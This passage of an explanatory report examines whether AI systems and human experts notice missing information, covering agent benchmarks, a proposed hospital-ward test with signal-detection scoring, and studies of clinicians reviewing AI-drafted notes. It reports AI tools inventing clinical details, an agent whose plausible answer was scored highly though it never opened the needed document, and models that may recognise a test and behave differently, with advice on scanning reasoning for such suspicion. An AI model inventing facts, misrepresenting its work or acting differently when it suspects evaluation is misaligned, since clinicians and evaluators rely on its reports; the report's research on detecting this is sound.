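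The table also has no row that gives detection and false-alarm rates for both experts and AI systems on the same gaps. The closest is the study in which physicians and models worked on the same difficult diagnoses, but it measured whether they reached the right diagnosis, not whether they noticed what was missing.

Of the AI systems covered here, hospital prediction programs and a language model that interviews a patient come closest to noticing gaps that only experience can reveal. But the hospital programs can learn only from the blanks on a fixed list, and the language model may just be working through a checklist.

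### Facts that agents can find but don't look for

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) measures how much it matters whether the user asks directly about the relevant fact. The benchmark uses deaths and departures from office that happened after each model's training data ended, with two requests about each event. For example, Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, died in March 2026. Agents were asked whether he was alive and, in a separate request, to suggest a few veteran British computer scientists to invite to write a foreword. They could search the web in both cases, and they passed the second test if they did not suggest Hoare.

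At high reasoning effort, agents answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly in nearly all configurations. When the request didn't mention the person, accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 percentage points with the models' own search tools, and by 40.5 points at low effort. The drops were smaller for people who had left office (15.0 and 18.7 points), probably because models are more likely to check whether someone still holds a post.

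The agents mostly failed because they didn't check. Phukan and colleagues gave all the models the same search tool and examined their searches. In 13 of 15 configurations, not checking explained more than three quarters of the failures on requests involving deaths. Even at high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 23% of these requests.

Like the Exocet commander, these agents had to doubt an assumption that nobody had questioned. But no expected event was missing, so they had no absent cue to notice. Phukan and colleagues also had to infer whether an agent had discovered the death. They kept a request only if the model named the dead person every time with search turned off, and then treated the person's absence from the agent's list as a sign of discovery. But searching can change a list of names for other reasons. Similar requests about living people would show how often searching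 removes a name that should have stayed.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does involve events that should have happened. It tests agents that answer questions using a company's records. In its "Silence" track, a rule links a trigger event to a response that should follow within a set time. For example, after a serious problem, someone should write a postmortem, a review of what went wrong. The track balances cases with and without the response, so an agent can't do well by always answering no. By default, 70% of the score depends on how the agent reached its answer, including whether it searched the places where the postmortem should be. But the question itself mentions the postmortem, as in "Was a postmortem written for escalation ESC-42?", so an agent that would never have thought about it can still get full marks.

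Other recent benchmarks have features that could be useful in a test of absent cues. *SentinelBench* (2026) has 100 monitoring tasks in simulated web environments that change regardless of what the agent does, and it measures how quickly the agent reacts. *HALO* (2026) evaluates proactive agents, which offer help without being asked. A reviewer checks each scenario without seeing the expected answer and has to infer from the events what help would be useful. The same check would suit scenarios with a missing event, because it would be unfair to expect a model to notice that something should have happened if a knowledgeable reviewer can't.

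### Two versions of the same morning

A test of the expert's skill could present each scenario in stages and in two versions, one with the expected event and one without it. Suppose a model assists on a hospital ward and updates the handover note for the next shift whenever news arrives. The ward's records for the past two weeks show that the laboratory phoned in every result by noon, but they don't point out this pattern.

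1. At 8:30, a nurse sends a patient's blood to the laboratory.
2. At 10:00, the model learns about breakfast, a visitor and a change of bed.
3. At 12:30, it gets a summary of the late morning. In the complete version, the laboratory has telephoned with a normal result. In the version with the gap, the pharmacy has telephoned about a delivery instead.
4. At 14:00, a doctor asks for the handover note.

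Nobody mentions the blood test again. A model that notices the missing result might write that it is overdue or suggest calling the laboratory. One that doesn't might leave the test out of the note or, worse, write that the result was normal.

The pharmacy's message should be as long and detailed as the laboratory's, so that length doesn't reveal the gap, as it may have done with the shortened bug reports. Length can also affect difficulty. When Fu and colleagues varied the length of AbsenceBench's documents, length accounted for about 55% of the variation in scores on poems, averaged over three models, but only 19% on number sequences and 8% on code changes.

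Some scenarios should have another version in which the call hasn't come but isn't due yet, because the nurse sent the blood only at 12:15. A model that reports a problem in this version too is probably following a checklist, as it would be if it reported one for the patient who ate the fish alone.

The model should write its notes freely, because asking whether it has any concerns, or giving it a list of possible ones, would hint that something is wrong. People who don't know which version the model received should judge whether a note mentions the missing call or what it implies. A general warning to "monitor the patient closely" shouldn't count. An LLM judge could help, because it would be looking for a statement in the note rather than an omission.

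If the model can use tools, the researchers should check its claims against a log of what it did. A note saying that the laboratory has confirmed a delay is worthless if the model never contacted the laboratory. In one of Flynt's examples, two LLM judges scored an agent's plausible response at 0.85 or higher, even though the agent had never opened the document its answer depended on.

### Why every gap needs a complete twin

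Here are some invented results for experts and a model. The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), the usual measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory.

| | Gaps flagged | Complete cases flagged | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 1.5 |
| Model | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 0.5 |

The model flags missing information in more than half of the complete scenarios. A test containing only scenarios with gaps would hide these false alarms, and the model would appear to beat the experts by 15 points.

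Signal detection theory assumes that complete cases and cases with gaps produce overlapping ranges of suspicion, each with the shape of a bell curve. The measure d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. To calculate it, convert each rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, and subtract:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

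Experts: 0.253 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.5

Model: 0.674 − 0.126 ≈ 0.5

A d′ of zero means that the person or model can't tell the two kinds of case apart. Unlike the detection rate, d′ stays the same when only the threshold moves, provided that the two curves have the same width. We can therefore estimate the model's detection rate at the experts' false-alarm rate of 10%. Its z-score would be 0.548 − 1.282 = −0.734, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 23%. That is less than half the experts' rate, although the model originally appeared to notice more gaps than they did.

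A small test could miss this difference. If we treat all the results as independent, a test with 50 pairs of scenarios would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 38 points for the model's 20-point difference, and about 34 to 66 points for the experts' difference. A test with 20 pairs couldn't rule out that the model was guessing.

Making half of the scenarios incomplete is efficient, but it would make the comparison with people unfair. The 2009 paper *Identifying Black Swans* reports that people respond more slowly to less probable events and often fail to notice unexpected ones. An expert who finds a gap in every second scenario will start looking for the next one, whereas a model that begins each scenario in a new session can't learn that gaps are common. The researchers could instead have 25 experts each read 20 scenarios, only two of them with gaps. That would still produce 50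 chances to notice a gap and 450 chances to raise a false alarm. No expert should see both versions of the same scenario.

### Finding out what experts expect

The researchers can't decide by themselves what should have happened, because the test is meant to measure knowledge that experts have and outsiders may lack. They could obtain that knowledge with a method from psychologists who study how people perceive social behaviour. Observers watch a sequence of actions and mark where one meaningful event ends and another begins. Researchers who study complex work have adapted this method for professionals watching data from their own field, to find out which changes in the data they treat as events.

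The most interesting marks for absent cues would come when nothing new has appeared. If several nurses stop the ward scenario shortly after noon and say that the laboratory should have called, they have identified an expectation that nobody suggested to them. One group of experts could also work through the complete version of each scenario, pausing at each stage to write down what should happen next and by when. The researchers would keep only the scenarios in which most of the group named the same event. A separate group would then take the test, because the first group would know what to look for.

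A training method called ShadowBox already compares people with a panel of experts, who don't have to be present. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed it to prepare firefighters for unusual emergencies. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several points. At each stop, they rank possible actions, goals or cues and explain their ranking. They then see how the experts ranked the same options and why, and note what the experts noticed that they missed.

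In *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, Klein and Borders (2016) used the method to teach US Marines to deal with civilians without antagonizing them. Among Marines who saw the experts' answers, the share of first choices that matched the experts' rose from 46% to 59% over four scenarios. Those who worked through the same scenarios without seeing the answers finished at 44%. The study shows that trainees can learn to agree with experts more often after about three hours, but it does not show that they do better with real civilians.

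ShadowBox would need changes before it could test whether people notice absent cues. Klein and Borders acknowledge that its ready-made options are strong prompts. If one option is to ask why the laboratory hasn't called, the trainee no longer has to notice that it hasn't. They also describe a video version that avoids this problem. Trainees click whenever they see something important, give a reason, and compare the time and place of each click with the experts'. The company that sells the training offers a similar product, described in ShadowBox's *Strengthening Cognitive Skills*. Missing information has no location on the screen, so the time and the reason would matter most.

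### When doubt should begin

A visible cue appears at a particular moment, but an absence becomes more informative as time passes. Suppose that 2% of blood samples go astray. Of the calls that do come, half arrive by 11:00, 90% by noon and 99% by 12:30. If there has been no call by noon, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(astray | no call by noon) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.17

The same calculation gives about 0.04 at 11:00 and 0.67 at 12:30. A nurse who worried at 11:00 would usually be wrong, while one who waited until the end of the shift would have ignored strong evidence for hours.

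Some experts Klein and colleagues interviewed handle this by setting themselves a deadline. When conditions don't improve as fast as expected, a forest firefighter sets "an egg timer in my mind" and withdraws if conditions keep getting worse. A surgeon would switch to open surgery if the team hadn't identified a particular duct within another five minutes.

The score should therefore record when the model first expresses doubt, not just whether it does. The two versions of the ward scenario are identical until the 12:30 update, so any earlier doubt about the blood test can't be a response to the missing call. Doubt at 12:30 would match the experts'. If the model first expresses doubt in the 14:00 handover note, that would be late. A model that notices the gap only when asked for the note may simply be checking what a complete note requires, which is an easier task.

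### Disagreement, memorized cases and suspicion

Experts may not agree on what should have happened. Klein and Borders began with eight experts and excluded five because their answers didn't reflect the approach the training was meant to teach, which was to win civilians' trust. This was sensible, since those five had a lot of combat experience but little experience of working cooperatively with civilians. But a test of how well experts do would be circular if it chose the experts by their answers. Researchers running such a test should decide beforehand who counts as an expert, preferably from a record of good results.

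Where qualified experts still disagree, ShadowBox shows trainees the minority view as well. A test could similarly account for disagreement by penalizing a model less for missing an expectation that six of ten experts share than for missing one that all ten share. Experts can also agree and be wrong, so some scenarios should come from real records whose outcome is known. Researchers should choose these at random from all the occasions when the expected event was missing, because choosing the memorable ones would reproduce the bias of the interviews.

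Models may also recognize a scenario from their training data. Any large language model has probably been trained on text about the dog in *Silver Blaze*, and many on text about the Exocet incident or the basement fire. Moving the missile report to an airport control tower might not disguise it enough. Phukan and colleagues avoid this problem by using events that happened after a model's training ended, and they can collect new ones automatically. A test of absent cues could use new, unpublished scenarios. Some could be set in invented workplaces, which would serve the same purpose as the fictional medicine that turns urine green. Professionals would have no advantage in an invented workplace, so the test would also need scenarios from real occupations.

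Finally, a model may suspect that it is being tested. A short scenario makes this more likely, because a blood sample stands out when few other details are given. Adding ordinary details, such as other samples and calls that lead nowhere, would help to make it less conspicuous. Researchers can also search the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking for words such as "test", "scenario" and "roleplay", although "test" will usually refer to a blood test in a hospital scenario.

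The complete twins provide some protection, because if suspicion makes a model object to everything, its false-alarm rate will rise along with its detection rate. But suspicion could also make the model search the record more carefully and find gaps it would miss in ordinary work, and the twins can't reveal that. One way to check is to mix a few of the scenarios into a long run of routine tasks and see whether the model's d′ falls.

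## Handing judgment to AI when it may not notice what is missing

Hospitals already let AI draft notes and summaries, without waiting for a test like this. Their main safeguard is a clinician who reads and signs each draft. This review catches invented facts better than missing ones. A doctor may notice an invented drug, but a note that leaves out an allergy may read just like a note about a patient who has none.

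Expertise helps with only some of these gaps. Grawitch (2026), in *AI Performs Good Enough — Until You Need It to Be Right*, argues that fluent, well-organized answers are now so easy to produce that they are weak evidence of good reasoning, and that people need to know a subject well to see what an answer has left out. A cardiologist may well notice that a list of possible diagnoses lacks an obvious one. But medical knowledge won't help the cardiologist discover that this patient is allergic to clindamycin if the AI system left that out of its summary. The cardiologist would have to check the record, and would see no reason to do so from reading the summary.

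The system may also have used little of the record. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a tool built into hospital record software. Doctors found it easy to use, but it regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of patient records.

### What a checker's pass is worth

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, 300 of which omit an important fact, and runs them through the single-call checker from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. In that paper, the checker flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes.

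| | Omits a fact | Complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 111 | 43 | 154 |
| Passed | 189 | 657 | 846 |

Of the 846 notes that pass, 189 (about 22%) still omit something, compared with 30% of notes before the check. A flag is much more informative, since 111 of the 154 flagged notes (about 72%) have an omission. A doctor should therefore take a flag seriously but treat a pass as only slightly more reassuring than no check.

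These rates may not hold in practice. On real scribes' notes, the same checker at the same threshold flagged far more notes, both with and without omissions. At those rates, only about 10% of the passed notes would have an omission, but staff would have to reread 565 of the 1,000 notes. With the threshold that the researchers later chose for real notes, about 23% of the passed notes would have an omission.

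The benefit also depends on how the doctor treats notes the checker passes. Suppose a doctor working without the checker catches 30% of omissions, roughly the rate for the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages. Then 210 of the 300 flawed notes get through. If the doctor rereads only the flagged notes and corrects all their omissions, 189 get through. If the doctor also reads the passed notes as carefully as before and still catches 30% of their omissions, about 132 get through.

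A busy clinic might choose the middle option, which saves the doctor from reading 846 notes and lets slightly fewer omissions through. But a doctor who catches half of all omissions, as clinicians with the source document did in another study, would let only 150 through without a checker. Relying on the checker would make that doctor's notes worse. Reading the notes the checker passed would also catch other kinds of error.

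### What doctors catch when they review AI drafts

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported claims the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

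An unsupported claim may stand out to a doctor who has just seen the child, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look normal. "RTA", for example, can mean either road traffic accident or renal tubular acidosis. The reported results do not include the number of omissions the doctors caught. Omissions are probably at least as hard to spot as wrong expansions, which the doctors could see on the page.

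None of the 117 final records had a discrepancy that reviewers rated as seriously consequential. But only 58 of those records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of such discrepancies in AI-assisted records could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the discharge information equally well in both groups.

A study at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, suggests that AI drafts can make reviewers prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust polished output and overlook its mistakes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, trainee doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries, but the senior doctors who read the results found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. If the trainees had edited less because the drafts were better, the senior doctors should have found fewer errors.

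In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. Because the survey relied on doctors' own reports, it could not count the omissions they had overlooked.

In South Korea, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, both by hand and by editing AI drafts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that the 50 drafts contained six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Every physician except the least experienced removed the invention. The researchers also checked the physicians' handwritten notes for the six omitted items, and 21 of 36 notes (58%) left out the same item as the AI draft. They take this as a sign that the items were not very important. That is plausible,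 but doctors and models could also both tend to omit important items, particularly if the model learned from doctors' notes.

Editing made the Korean notes slightly less complete. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports average completeness scores of 4.34 out of 5 for the raw drafts, 4.23 for the edited versions and 4.03 for the notes that physicians wrote themselves. Some of the deleted details may have been unnecessary, but the drop should still worry a hospital that expects human review to fill gaps.

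These studies also show that physicians' own notes can be incomplete. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that rushed physicians routinely write incomplete summaries, and that AI drafts based on electronic records reduced safety risks. At a Dutch hospital, however, AI summaries were less complete than physicians' summaries, though about as correct. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports this result from 292 pairs, which clinicians compared without knowing whether a physician or AI had written each summary. Both reviewers trusted the AI version in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%.

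Some gaps may be acceptable if AI drafts save physicians enough time and strain. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports on a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians used AI-generated summaries. The summaries had little potential for harm, and the physicians reported less burnout. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), which seems to describe the same pilot, still calls missing details the main concern.

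### Klein's objections and the case for machines

Klein, whose fieldwork supplied the Exocet and basement-fire cases, thinks many people underrate experts. In *The Difference Between Expertise and Experts* (Psychology Today, 2025), he describes a "war" on expertise and disagrees with technologists who present language models as more competent than skilled people.

Garfield, in *Lucidea's Lens*, reproduces Klein's criticism of a study that compared a machine-learning program with emergency physicians on heart problems. Klein objects that the program learned from patients' outcomes, while physicians rarely find out what happened to a patient after their shift. He also suspects that the program relied on "smuggled expertise", because the hospital records it learned from contained the staff's own judgments. About 20 of the 16,405 available variables gave the program most of its accuracy, few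 enough to teach to physicians.

The objection about smuggled expertise seems right for Epic's first sepsis model, which relied partly on clinicians' suspicions, but it applies much less to the second version. The objection about learning is a weaker reason to prefer physicians. It explains why the program had an advantage, but a hospital choosing between the program and physicians has to consider how well each performs now. It is a better argument for giving physicians more feedback, which AI systems could help provide.

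The strongest evidence against Klein's general position comes from forecasting, where information is always incomplete. AI systems now match professional forecasters on questions from the site Metaculus, as Ben Wilson reported in December 2026, so they can evidently weigh incomplete evidence about as well as skilled people do.

But forecasters know from the question what to think about. A forecaster asked whether a treaty will be signed by June has a reason to look for preparations and to notice that there are none. Nobody asks a nurse handing over a ward about the laboratory's call. Human experience may also be less of an advantage in forecasting than in nursing, because expertise needs reliable cues. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, add that either humans or algorithms may learn such cues, so an AI system with enough records of ordinary mornings on the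 ward might learn to expect the call too.

Machines are also faster than people, and they don't get tired. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors in radiology reports and senior radiologists found 89.3%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, and the radiologists took 25.1. People also vary greatly in how many errors they catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes twelve radiologists whose detection rates for words missing from reports ranged from 42% to 92%. Those omissions were detectable from the report itself, so they were easier to find than a missing allergy.

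### Whether reliance on AI weakens expectations

People learn what to expect by doing the work. A trainee who writes a discharge summary from scratch has to decide what the next doctor needs to know, and may discover that a test result never came back. If the trainee edits an AI draft instead, they start with information the AI has already selected, much like the mechanics with the shortened fault tree, and may never ask about the result. If this happens often enough, the trainee may not learn what information to expect, and so may not notice when it is missing.

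Rousse and Scapini argue that professions should rebuild apprenticeship for this reason. They want novices to use AI under human mentors, in ways that build experience instead of bypassing it. They call their answer exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measurement.

There is some evidence that people with little experience use AI output less critically. The least experienced Korean physician left the invented splint in the note. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes a writing study in which many technologists pasted AI suggestions into articles because they lacked the judgment to adapt them. But these people already lacked experience, so neither example shows that AI made anyone less skilled. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same clinicians without AI before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with colleagues who had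 not used it.

AI systems could also help doctors build their own intuition. A system could tell emergency physicians what happened to their patients a month later, or ask a trainee to predict the next test result before showing it. The trainee would then get the quick feedback that intuition needs.

### Arrangements for different kinds of gap

Where a complete original exists, an ordinary comparison program can find what is missing. The other kinds of gap call for different arrangements.

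| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses | Gaps it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of required information | Blanks for listed items | Anything not on the list | Those that a task's requirements reveal |
| Statement of what the system did not see | Files and images it never opened | Facts that nobody recorded | Missing inputs, such as an X-ray that failed to upload |
| Second checker | Some facts that are in the source but not the draft | Facts missing from the source too | Those that a source document reveals |
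| Expert who forms expectations first | Expected events that did not happen | Whatever the expert does not think of | Those that only experience reveals |

**Required-information lists** work well for routine items such as allergies, current medicines and pending test results. A longer list catches more gaps but also raises more false alarms. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested a fact-checking pipeline that flagged notes lacking critical facts. When the pipeline also flagged notes lacking less important facts, it caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission instead of 24.6%, but it also flagged 35.7% of complete notes instead of 2.7%. A clinic therefore has to decide which facts a note must contain. Staff may also stop thinking about anything that isn't on the list.

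A statement of what the system did not read would have been useful with the hospital tool that ignored most records. It could list which documents the system opened and did not open, and the date of the latest entry it used. The software should compile this from a log rather than rely on the model, because a model that describes an image nobody attached may also fail to report that the image is missing.

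As a related safeguard, NYU Langone now links every fact in an AI-written summary to its source. The links make invented facts easier to catch, but they don't help a doctor find facts the system left out. Showing the doctor which parts of the record the summary didn't use would help more with omissions. The doctor could then see, for example, that the summary used nothing from last week's allergy clinic.

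**A second checker** may add less than expected, because checkers tend to miss the same things. On notes with omissions from 112 consultations, the single call flagged at least one note in 77 consultations and the pipeline in 59. Together they flagged notes in 84, only seven more than the single call alone. If their successes had been unrelated, the total would have been about 95. Some overlap was likely anyway, because some consultations had more flawed notes than others, which gave both checkers more chances to flag one.

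Staff may also disagree about a checker's flags. The same paper describes a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the automated reviewer was too strict, and it's impossible to tell which from the percentages alone.

**Having an expert form expectations first** is the only one of these safeguards aimed directly at absent cues. Before opening the AI's handover note, a nurse could take a minute to write down what should have happened since the last shift, such as a call from the laboratory or a fall in a patient's temperature. The nurse would then look for each item in the note and find out why any were missing. A doctor could do something similar with Klein's pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain what went wrong. Before signing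 a discharge summary, the doctor would imagine the patient back in hospital within a week and ask what was missing from the summary.

The experiments suggest that people overlook gaps when someone else's question or diagram directs their attention. It makes sense, then, to have people write down what they expect before they see the AI's version, though this is an inference from those experiments. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, reports that approval of notes was highest when clinicians drafted them with AI, but approval does not show that a note is complete. A trial is needed to find out whether writing down expectations helps nurses or doctors catch more gaps.

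Forming expectations also takes time. At one minute per note, 1,000 notes would take almost 17 hours, so a clinic might reserve the method for high-risk patients and a random sample of the notes its checker has passed. The clinic could also use the sample to estimate how many passed notes have omissions. If experts reviewed 100 of the 846 passed notes and found omissions in 22, the clinic could estimate that between 14% and 30% of all its passed notes had an omission that an expert would notice. The share with any omission would probably be higher, because the experts would miss some too.
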